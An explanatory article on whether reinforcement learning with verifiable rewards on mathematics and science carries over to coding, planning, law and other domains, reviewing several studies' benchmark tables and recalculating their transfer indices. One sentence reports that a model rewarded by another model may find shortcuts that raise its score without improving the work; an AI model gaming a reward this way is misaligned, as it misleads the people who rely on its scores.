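# Whether reasoning trained by reinforcement on science problems carries over to other domains

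## How reasoning is trained by reinforcement, and how transfer is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program or a measurement can check. The model writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Most early work used mathematics and programming problems, but by 2025 researchers were also training models this way on chemistry, biology and physics. It is less clear whether training on a science such as chemistry improves a model's other abilities, such as writing code or reading a contract, worsens them, or leaves them unchanged.

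Whether reasoning trained on science problems carries over to other domains matters for policy because some rules and proposals treat narrow or scientific models more lightly than general ones. That is reasonable if training on science produces ability in science and little else. If it also improves programming and planning, the label "scientific" describes the model's training data but is a poor guide to its abilities. A model can also be general without this transfer if its developers started from a general model and the science training left its other abilities intact.

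### From raw text to checked answers

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to improve the predictions. The resulting base model holds a good deal of knowledge, but it tends to continue a text rather than answer a question.

A model that must answer immediately has only a few tokens to work with. Chain of thought gives it more by having it write out intermediate steps, each of which becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that prompting alone can bring this out, with a few worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

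Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reason without needing the prompt trick. Developers collect good answers, often with reasoning written by a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, began this way with ether0, a 24-billion-parameter chemistry model from the research organisation FutureHouse. Their 14,021 demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, a large general reasoning model, and a second model shortened them. The researchers kept demonstrations that ended in a wrong answer. R1 was right less than 1% of the time on many of the tasks, and the purpose of SFT was to give the next stage of training a usable starting point.

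RLVR, the next stage, needs no demonstrations. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open family of language models. In its method, an answer earns a fixed reward if the checking function finds it correct and nothing otherwise. The method then subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. Nobody grades the reasoning. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and applied RLVR directly to a base model. The model's one-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

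### One training step in numbers

RLVR specifies a kind of reward, which more than one algorithm can use. *Tulu 3* used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the common choice, which removes the second network and instead scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question. The original GRPO runs took their rewards from a trained reward model rather than a rule-based checker, and later work combined GRPO with verifiable rewards.

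Take one question and eight sampled answers, two of them correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. The advantage of answer *i*, with reward *r*, is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

which gives about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in an answer carries that answer's advantage. The algorithm then changes the weights so that the tokens of the two correct answers become more probable and those of the six wrong answers less so. A mistaken step inside a lucky answer gets the same credit as the sound steps around it.

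Clipping and a KL penalty keep each update small. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it is outside a set range, such as 20% either side of its old value. The KL penalty pulls the whole model back towards the reference model. Its strength varies widely between runs, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so their penalty slowed the model's drift without holding it near its starting point.

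The same arithmetic gives quite different pushes at other success rates:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on training because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, since it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always misses. When all eight answers score the same, the model has no difference to learn from. Narayanan and colleagues found that such questions could make up 90% of a training batch, and they kept a store of questions with recently mixed results to draw on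 instead. GRPO therefore trains the model on things it already does some of the time, which leaves open how much of a later gain is new ability and how much is old ability used more reliably.

### Why science suits the method

Science and mathematics offer many problems whose answers are hard to produce but easy to check. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of solubility. A chemist may be able to measure a given molecule's solubility accurately, but designing a molecule with a chosen solubility can be very difficult. They used three kinds of verifier for their 640,730 training problems. Ordinary code checked things such as whether a proposed molecule had the right formula. Trained predictors estimated properties such as solubility. For properties that no program predicts well, such as scent, the model chose among options, and its choice was checked against experimental results. These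 checks vary in strictness, since a predictor can be wrong and a model can guess the right option.

Writing has no comparable verifier. Guo and colleagues report that when another model assigns the reward, the model in training may find shortcuts that raise its score without improving the work. Developers care about transfer partly because training on problems that can be checked automatically might also improve work that can't be.

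### Gains, losses and what was already there

Transfer is a change in performance on tasks outside the training domain, caused by the training run and measured against the starting model, which is the model just before that run. A change for the worse is called forgetting. A high score after training is not evidence of transfer or forgetting, because it doesn't separate retained ability, which the model already had, from gained ability, which the run added. If a model trained on chemistry writes good code, the first step is to check how well its starting model wrote code.

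A low score after reinforcement training shows forgetting only if the model scored higher before it. Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero as limited in writing and open-domain question answering, but its starting model was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions and may have done no better.

An average score can also hide gains and losses that offset each other. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 law questions correctly before a training run and 62 after it. It may have gained two correct answers and lost none, or gained 17 and lost 15. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) distinguishes these cases by tracking each question through training. It counts a right answer that becomes wrong as forgetting, and a wrong answer that becomes right as a gain.

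Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measure transfer with a Transferability Index, which is the average relative gain on a group of tests outside mathematics divided by the average relative gain on mathematics tests, multiplied by 100. Anything above zero counts as positive transfer. The sign is informative, but the size can mislead badly, so it is safer to compare raw scores on each test. One of their SFT models has an index of +741.5 on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, against +79.6 for the model they trained with RLVR. Yet the SFT model got worse on two of the four tests in that group, falling from 29.7 to 23.5 on a coding test and from 37.6 to 35.0 on a medical one. Its index is high mostly because its score on a planning test rose from 10.7 to 69.3 and its gain in mathematics, the divisor, was small.

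### What a sound test needs

A fair comparison holds the starting model fixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other domains, so a result from one starting model is weak evidence about another. A fair comparison also has to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is often impossible with published models. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, looked for released models that had been trained with RLVR from a named public base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between, and found that ten of 22 candidates qualified.

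Each training run should cover a single domain. A run on a mixture of mathematics, code and science may produce a better model, but nobody can tell from its final scores which domain caused the improvement. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports separate runs on 1,000 questions from each of several domains, and the effect on the other domains differed markedly depending on the training domain.

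Tests of transfer must fall outside the training domain, so evaluators need to know what the training data contained. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) uses physics as the outside subject for 20 models trained on competition mathematics. Where developers disclosed the training mixture, physics made up at most about 1% of it, except for one model whose data included science and engineering problems. The mixture for one other model is unknown. Without this check, a gain in physics could come from training on physics problems.

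A comparison run on other data is the requirement experimenters most easily skip, since it can double the cost of an experiment. *DeepSeekMath* includes such a comparison, though for pretraining rather than RLVR. It tested whether training on code helps mathematics by giving a small model 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 2.9% to 21.9%. A second copy, trained on general text instead of code, reached 19.1%, so only the 2.8-point difference is evidence for a benefit specific to code. A chemistry run needs the same kind of comparison. If an equally long run on puzzles improves programming just as much, the improvement is not specific to chemistry.

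The measured gain also depends on how the scoring program reads answers. Training often rewards a model for putting its final answer in a marked box. If the scoring program reads only the box, a starting model that writes the right answer in plain prose scores zero, and the trained model appears to have learned something. Lyu measured this effect by scoring the same stored outputs with different programs. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, a mathematics-trained model gained 30.6 points under two programs that read only the box. The gain was 9.8 points under Lyu's own program, which accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside the box, and 1.0 point under a third public program, which is better at picking letters out of prose.

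Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the multiple-choice gain outside mathematics was a change of format in this sense. On a 32-billion-parameter pair, the share was about 2%, with a wide margin of error, because the starting model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu chose the prompts and which scoring program to use for each test, so 82% is not an estimate of the error in published results. It is still large enough that a small model's gain outside mathematics is suspect until someone has re-scored the outputs.

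One way to separate gains in reasoning from gains in formatting is to use a test whose answer format the starting model already handles. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) does this for models trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. On GSM8K, the starting model already formatted its answers correctly and scored 0.83. With the same prompt, it scored 0.88 after RLVR and 0.82 after SFT alone. The gain from RLVR is small but hard to attribute to formatting.

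Answer length can mislead in a similar way. A model that runs out of tokens before it answers scores zero, even if it could have solved the problem with more. Yang found that at limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score between starting and trained models came from changes in how often they finished in time. Yang then selected the problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit. On these, the trained models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but with 64,000 tokens the starting models scored 0.80. Finishing sooner lowers token costs, but it doesn't mean a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

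### How far a claim reaches

Even a well-run test supports claims only about the kinds of tasks it includes, and researchers use "out-of-domain" for tasks that differ from the training tasks by very different amounts. The weakest claim is transfer to other tasks in the same science, as when training on predicting reactions helps a model predict solubility, because such tasks share much of their knowledge and notation. *DeepSeekMath* uses the term in this sense. Its training questions came from two English mathematics sets, and its out-of-domain tests were other mathematics tests, some in Chinese and some that allowed the model to run programs.

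A stronger claim is that the reasoning transfers to another structured subject, such as from chemistry to code. The facts differ, but working in steps and checking the result helps in both. The strongest claim is that it transfers to unrelated work such as law or conversation, where the facts are different and often no single answer is correct.

Huan and colleagues' groups of tests correspond roughly to these distances. Beyond mathematics, one group covers other reasoning tasks (code, planning, and science and medical questions). Another, which they call non-reasoning, covers conversational question answering, instruction following, detecting false statements and everyday common sense. Improvement in the non-reasoning group is good evidence of broad transfer, but its tasks still differ from work such as drafting a contract, so a claim about legal work would need tests of legal work.

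## Training on mathematics alone and testing on other tasks

Training on mathematics alone gives a fairly clean test of transfer. In July 2025, Huan and colleagues audited more than 20 open models that had already been through reasoning training, then trained their own from a single starting model. They concluded that reinforcement learning on mathematics also improves a model's performance on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics often damages abilities the model already had. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, repeated the central experiment and added a second starting model. They found stronger evidence that SFT causes damage than that reinforcement learning helps on other tasks.

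### The audit of released models

Huan and colleagues used four tests in each of their three groups. The mathematics tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The other reasoning tests were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (coding), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (healthcare exams). The non-reasoning tests were CoQA (questions about a passage), IFEval (instructions that a program can check), HaluEval (false statements) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

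Most models that had become good at mathematics did not carry the gains over, and some became much worse at other tasks. A reasoning version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, scored 63.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 8.3 for its starting model. It also improved from 49.3 to 66.8 on the science questions, but it fell from 81.8 to 24.7 on IFEval and from 72.4 to 4.2 on HaluEval.

Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index is the ratio of a model's gains outside mathematics to its gains in mathematics. On the non-reasoning group, the index was negative for all nine SFT models with a listed value and positive for five of the six models trained with RLVR.

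However, the released models also differed in their starting points. All six RLVR models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models that could already follow instructions and so could lose more of that ability. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, scored 47.4 on IFEval as a base model and 80.0 in its instruction-trained version. Of the two SFT models that started from a base model, one improved on IFEval from 32.2 to 46.3, and the other fell from 69.2 to 31.7. The only RLVR model with a negative index, DAPO-Qwen-32B, started from an unusually high 83.8 on IFEval and dropped to 59.8.

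The training data varied too. General-Reasoner, one of the RLVR models, was trained on chemistry and business questions as well as mathematics. The audit is good evidence that training for mathematical reasoning often coincides with worse performance on other tasks, but weak evidence that SFT is the cause.

### One starting model, two ways of training

To remove these differences, Huan and colleagues trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RLVR. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. For RLVR, they used GRPO with 16 sampled answers per question and no KL penalty.

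Both methods went through the problems about one and a half times, but RLVR involved sampling more than a million answers. The SFT run's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was also 50 times as high as the RLVR run's. Some of the difference in forgetting could come from those larger updates.

Huan and colleagues list two SFT models, labelled "think" and "no-think", which are Qwen's terms for answering with and without long deliberation first. The scores are percentages.

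| Test | Starting model | RLVR | SFT (think) | SFT (no-think) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
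| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA (passage questions) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The RLVR model improved on all twelve tests, though by less than a point on IFEval. The think version of the SFT model nearly matched the RLVR model on three of the four mathematics tests but got worse at coding, healthcare questions and all four non-reasoning tasks.

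The two methods improved science scores by similar amounts, with RLVR adding 15.1 points on GPQA-Diamond and SFT with thinking adding 13.3. This is evidence that mathematics training can help with science, but it gives little reason to choose one method over the other. The methods differed much more on coding, where RLVR raised scores by 10.9 points and SFT with thinking lowered them by 7.8.

### Recalculating the Transferability Index

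These scores are enough to recompute the Transferability Index. For the RLVR model, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests (the rise in each score divided by the starting score) are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.76. The relative gains on the non-reasoning tests are 1.82 for CoQA, 0.09 for MC-TACO, 0.01 for IFEval and 0.14 for HaluEval, which average 0.52. Dividing the second average by the first and multiplying by 100 gives an index of 29.3. Nearly all of that comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index is about 5.

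ACPBench has the same effect on the other-reasoning group, where its relative gain is 5.11 and the next largest is 0.37. The index calculated from the scores is about 84 (Huan and colleagues report 79.6), and it drops to 15 without ACPBench.

| Model | Other reasoning | Without ACPBench | Non-reasoning | Without CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | +83.9 | +15.0 | +29.3 | +4.6 |
| SFT (think) | +85.7 | −0.5 | −41.2 | −37.4 |
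| SFT (no-think) | +741.5 | −24.9 | −250.3 | −246.7 |

Across all four tests of other reasoning, SFT with thinking scores slightly higher than RLVR. Without ACPBench, the outlier, RLVR scores higher. The ranking that Huan and colleagues argue for is therefore clearer without that test, but the transfer is much smaller than their index suggests.

The no-think model's index of 741.5 comes from dividing by a mean relative gain on mathematics of only 0.18, about a tenth of the RLVR model's gain. Without ACPBench, the no-think model's index is below zero.

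Some of the positive values in the audit have even less support. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR has a non-reasoning index of +104.5, the highest listed. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, while its scores on the other two tests got slightly worse. A Llama model has an index of +76.1 largely because its CoQA score rose from 0.2 to 0.7. Huan and colleagues report a non-reasoning index of +38.9 for General-Reasoner, but the scores they list give about −6. The claim that five of six RLVR models transferred to non-reasoning tasks is therefore weak.

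### Starting scores that are too low to believe

Both tests that dominate the index have very low starting scores. The starting model scored 10.7 on ACPBench, which is multiple-choice here, and guessing would beat that score on any such test with nine or fewer options. Even a model that cannot plan should score at chance, so the starting model probably often failed to give an answer in a form the scoring program could read.

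Cheng and colleagues tested the same starting model on ACPBench with its native chat template, the standard layout for a conversation with the model, and let it write up to 32,768 tokens. It scored 54.3 before their own mathematics training and 66.1 after, a gain of 11.8 points compared with the original 54.7. The two training runs were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but most of the original planning gain probably came from a change of format.

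The CoQA result is harder to settle, because the starting model scored only 11.8 in the Berkeley tests as well. CoQA gives the model a passage containing the answers, and the expected reply is usually a word or a short phrase. Cheng and colleagues score it with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that match the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model included. If the reference is the single word "white", a correct six-word sentence containing it scores about 29 out of 100, and a correct hundred-word response containing it once scores about 2.

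A low CoQA score can therefore mean that a model's answers are too long. Instruction-trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters scored only 8.1 and 9.4 in the audit, though they can almost certainly understand a short passage. RLVR on mathematics may have taught the model to stop once it has answered, which is useful but isn't a transfer of mathematical reasoning.

The same problem exaggerates the losses from SFT. HaluEval questions take a "Yes" or "No" answer, so a model that had forgotten everything about the subject could still score near 50 by guessing. The SFT models scored 2.3 and 3.3. Ignorance can't explain scores that low, and it's much more likely that the models weren't giving a readable answer at all.

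As a baseline, Huan and colleagues tested the official instruction-trained Qwen3-14B with and without a prompt marker that calls for long deliberation. Adding the marker lowered the model's scores from 90.5 to 42.9 on IFEval, from 70.7 to 5.5 on HaluEval and from 44.1 to 2.6 on CoQA. These drops were as large as the ones attributed to SFT, but forgetting can't explain them because the weights were the same in both tests.

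A model that no longer answers in the required form is still worse to use. In one of the paper's examples, the models had to write a resignation email and begin by repeating the request, with nothing before it. The RLVR model did so. The SFT model began by reasoning about the task, which broke the instruction, and then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens. Its knowledge of how to write an email may have been intact, and a failure of this kind should be easier to repair than a loss of knowledge.

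### The Berkeley follow-up

Cheng and colleagues took their mathematics problems from the same collection and ran GRPO for 200 steps, against 140 in the original, with otherwise similar settings. One of their starting models was again Qwen3-14B-Base. The other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. Their 14 tests outside mathematics include all eight that Huan and colleagues had used. On those eight, RLVR changed the scores by the following number of points:

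| Test | Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| ACPBench | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| HeadQA | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| CoQA | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| MC-TACO | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| IFEval | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

For Qwen, scores moved in the same direction in the original experiment and the Berkeley run on six of the eight tests. The gains in science and coding are the most believable, because the two groups measured almost the same starting scores (42.6 and 42.4 on GPQA-Diamond, 29.7 and 29.4 on LiveCodeBench), but they were much smaller in the Berkeley run. On the six tests other than ACPBench and CoQA, the average change was +6.8 points in the original experiment, +2.0 in the Berkeley run on Qwen and −2.2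 on Gemma.

Across the 14 outside tests, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and their scores moved in opposite directions on eight. Two of those eight involve changes of less than a point, but on the other six both models' scores moved by more than two points. On a test of scientific knowledge, Qwen rose from 42.2 to 46.4 while Gemma fell from 36.7 to 32.5. On a test of calling software tools in a fixed format, Qwen fell from 30.9 to 22.7 while Gemma rose from 43.3 to 52.6.

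Both models became worse at following instructions, at spotting false statements, and on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, two safety tests of whether a model refuses requests it should refuse. Qwen's score on WildGuardTest fell from 74.0 to 66.3, and Gemma's from 77.1 to 75.9. The training problems had nothing to do with safety, but Qwen's drop is large enough to matter to a developer planning to release the model.

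Some of this forgetting is a change of habit, and some looks like poorer judgement. In a tool-use example from Cheng and colleagues, Qwen had to request five facts about axolotls. It made the correct call both before and after training, but the trained model then asked for the tool's output, simulated further interaction and repeated the call, and the grader marked it wrong. In a HaluEval example, the trained model used the required format but accepted a false claim about which of two magazines began first, which the starting model had rejected.

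The two groups' Qwen runs also ended with very different mathematics scores. The original model reached 55.7 on AIME 2024, while the Berkeley model reached 33.1 despite training for longer. A weaker gain in mathematics may account for some of the weaker transfer. The gap also suggests that results from this kind of training are sensitive to details. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics, the AIME 2024 score was 46.2. Small differences between single runs don't mean much if a modest change in the data can move a mathematics score by 13 points.

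### Does RLVR generalize while SFT forgets?

The evidence supports the claim about forgetting reasonably well. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models by SFT on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. This made Gemma worse on all 14 outside tests and Qwen worse on ten. On the 13 tests other than CoQA, SFT lowered the average score by 16.5 points for Qwen and 24.1 for Gemma, while RLVR changed it by +0.5 and −1.1 respectively. A developer who wants to improve a model's mathematics with little effect on its other abilities has good reason to prefer RLVR to SFT on another model's long solutions.

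It is less clear how much SFT makes a model forget, since several of the largest losses show the same signs of a format failure. Both SFT models scored exactly 0.0 on HaluEval and on the scientific knowledge test. The scientific knowledge test had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which a model trained to deliberate at length could use up before it answered.

HeadQA and MC-TACO avoid the problem with the Berkeley tests because their scoring program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Qwen scored no worse on either test after SFT. It went from 36.1 to 36.4 on HeadQA and from 50.0 to 66.7 on MC-TACO, close to the 37.0 and 63.5 it reached with RLVR. Gemma did get worse, but on MC-TACO it lost about as much with RLVR (8.4 points) as with SFT (9.1). The gap between the methods is therefore much narrower when the form of the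 answer can't affect the score, although these are only two tests and this way of scoring also prevents a model from reasoning before it answers.

SFT also taught Qwen more in some areas. In the Berkeley experiment, the SFT model scored 63.0 on AIME 2024 and the RLVR model scored 33.1. On GPQA-Diamond, which tests science, they scored 56.1 and 47.3. This difference in learning makes it awkward to compare how much the two models forgot. A fairer comparison would stop both training runs at the same level of mathematics and then measure the losses.

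The length of the SFT runs may also matter. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that performance in other domains can fall early in SFT, then recover and improve with more training. Both groups stopped SFT after one and a half passes through the data, possibly during such a dip, so their models might have done better with longer training. The paper also finds that the outcome depends on data quality and the starting model's ability. This fits the Berkeley results, in which training on the same solutions from a Qwen model harmed Gemma much more than it harmed another Qwen model.

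In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues changed their explanation and attributed the difference to whose answers the model learns from. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just written, and off-policy when the answers come from another source. They report that on-policy training transfers better with either reinforcement or supervised learning. RLVR is on-policy by design and the usual form of SFT is not, so the effect of on-policy training was easy to mistake for an effect of reinforcement. The revised claim is more plausible than the original because it doesn't require anything special about rewards, but it doesn't explain why on-policy training on the same mathematics helped Qwen and mostly failed to help Gemma.

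The evidence that RLVR generalizes is much weaker than the evidence that it causes less forgetting. Two groups have found a moderate gain on science questions and coding for one starting model. There was also a gain in planning, but it shrank by more than three quarters under different test conditions. Gemma showed almost none of these gains.

Gemma is an imperfect counterexample, though, because it barely improved at mathematics and so had little new ability to carry over. RLVR raised its scores on MATH500 and the two AIME competitions by 2.0 to 4.4 points and slightly lowered its score on the fourth mathematics test. Gemma had also learned to follow instructions before RLVR began, whereas Qwen3-14B-Base had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning to work through a question and finish with a clear answer, whatever the subject.

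## Eighteen released models and three single-domain training runs

Experiments that train only on mathematics can't show whether another subject would transfer better. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one small model, one each on mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive questions. They also compared released reasoning models with their starting models, using 14 in the June 2025 version of the paper and 18 in the 2026 ICLR conference version.

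They concluded that gains from RLVR carry over between mathematics and code, but not from either one to subjects such as law and finance. Their scores do show little benefit for law and finance, but are much weaker evidence of harm, because most of the losses come from one or two tests.

### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu and colleagues explain their results by dividing reasoning into two kinds. Structured reasoning, as in mathematics and code, follows logical steps and exact formal rules. Unstructured reasoning has no fixed sequence of steps and requires knowledge of the world, interpretation and working with incomplete information, as when a lawyer pieces together an answer from a long document.

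Their 16 tests include four on mathematics and seven on programming, all of which they class as structured. The five knowledge-intensive tests are PubMedQA and MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), FinBench (finance) and TabFact (judging whether a table supports a statement). None of the tests covers physics or chemistry, so the medical tests are the closest to science.

### The released models

For the June version, the researchers searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for reasoning models and kept those with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and disclosed training data. Across the final 18, the average change was +2.87 points on tests in a model's training domain and −3.19 points on other tests. Individual models varied far more than that, as these examples from the June version show:

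| Model | Training subject | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Mathematics | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | Mathematics | +4.3 | −1.3 |
| Open-RS3 | Mathematics | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | Code | +4.6 | +4.0 |
| ZR1-1.5B | Code, mathematics | +2.8 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-8B | Code, mathematics | +7.0 | −26.4 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B | Code | +30.1 | −23.3 |
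| Fino1-8B | Finance | −3.8 | −27.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Instruction following | +7.1 | +13.2 |

The June version prints Skywork's out-of-domain change as −2.64, but the gap listed beside it shows that this is a misprint for −26.41.

Skywork, Absolute Zero and Fino1 account for the entire average loss out of domain. Without them, the out-of-domain average is about +1.3. The in-domain average is just as sensitive to individual models, falling from +2.87 to −0.22 without Absolute Zero and the last model on the final list.

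LegalBench also dominates the out-of-domain averages, which count every question equally and so give more weight to tests with more questions. Fino1 lost 32.4 points on LegalBench and at most 19.8 on any other test outside finance. Its out-of-domain average fell by 27.9 points, so LegalBench must account for at least 64% of the weight. The three models with large losses all fell from about 61% on LegalBench to between 17.5% and 33.9%.

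Some of these changes look like formatting failures. Skywork's score on TabFact fell from 64.2 to 7.1, far below chance on a test with two possible answers. Format also explains some of the gains. Absolute Zero's starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, scored 0.5 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 67.3. The 7B model could almost certainly write simple Python already, so most of its rise to 76.8 after training is probably not new ability.

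The gain measured for another model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, depends heavily on measuring the starting model properly. The June version reported an out-of-domain gain of 46.3 points. The scores in the later version put the change between −9.6 and +3.8 points on each of the five tests outside mathematics and code, the subjects the model was trained on.

The most informative comparison is among the five models in the table that share a starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. These are DeepScaleR, STILL-3, Open-RS3, DeepCoder and ZR1. Their out-of-domain scores changed by −0.3 points on average, which is close to no effect. ZR1 had the largest loss because its FinBench score fell from 52.0 to 26.6. It improved on the other four knowledge tests.

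### Odds ratios and significance

Hu and colleagues report changes as odds ratios as well as in points. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The model they trained on mathematics rose from 17.5 to 20.3 on LiveCodeBench, so its odds rose from 17.5/82.5 = 0.212 to 20.3/79.7 = 0.255. Dividing the new odds by the old gives an odds ratio of 1.20. The ratio is above 1 when a model improves and below 1 when it gets worse.

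To combine several tests into one ratio, they calculate

θ = Σ n·a(1 − b) / Σ n·b(1 − a)

where *n* is the number of answers scored on a test, *a* is the trained model's accuracy and *b* is the starting model's accuracy. Suppose the two models' successes were unrelated. The top of the fraction would then be the expected number of answers that only the trained model got right, and the bottom would be the number that only the starting model got right.

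The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test then gives the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect. Hu and colleagues call a result significant if that probability is below 5%. With so many questions, even very small changes can be significant, such as an out-of-domain fall of 0.47 points in one of their runs.

The calculation accounts for random variation in the models' answers but not in their training. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and the main comparison uses one run for each subject.

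### One model trained on three subjects

For the controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, one on coding problems and one on knowledge-intensive questions from many subjects, using 40,000 examples for each. They used another model to filter mathematics, code and questions that only required recalling a fact out of the knowledge set. Each run used GRPO with the same settings and went through its data once.

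On their measures, the mathematics and code runs significantly improved performance in the training domain and significantly worsened it elsewhere. Mathematics training helped with code more reliably than code training helped with mathematics. The knowledge run significantly improved mathematics, left code about the same and significantly worsened knowledge-intensive tasks, its intended domain.

The pattern looks weaker if each test counts equally, which stops LegalBench from dominating. The changes in average score, in points, are then:

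| Tests | Mathematics run | Code run | Knowledge run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | +2.9 | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| Code (7 tests) | +1.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge (5 tests) | −1.4 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Knowledge without FinBench (4 tests) | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Code training barely improved the average code score, and its gains did not carry over to every kind of programming task. It raised BigCodeBench from 11.2 to 25.3 and MBPP from 47.4 to 54.0, but lowered HumanEval from 65.2 to 53.0 and USACO, a set of competition problems, from 5.2 to 0.0.

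Most of the decline on knowledge-intensive tasks was on FinBench, where scores fell by 7.3 points after training on mathematics, 4.8 after code and 10.6 after knowledge questions. LegalBench scores changed by no more than half a point in any run. On the medical tests, PubMedQA scores rose by 2.0 to 4.6 points, while MedQA scores fell by 2.8 to 4.0.

Mathematics and code training therefore gave no clear benefit in medicine, law or finance, and the only large loss was in finance. That loss probably doesn't come from a mismatch between structured and unstructured reasoning, because it was largest in the knowledge run.

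### Does unstructured reasoning contain structured reasoning?

Knowledge training helped mathematics, but mathematics training did not help with knowledge-intensive tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains the essential parts of structured reasoning, so practising unstructured reasoning also trains structured reasoning.

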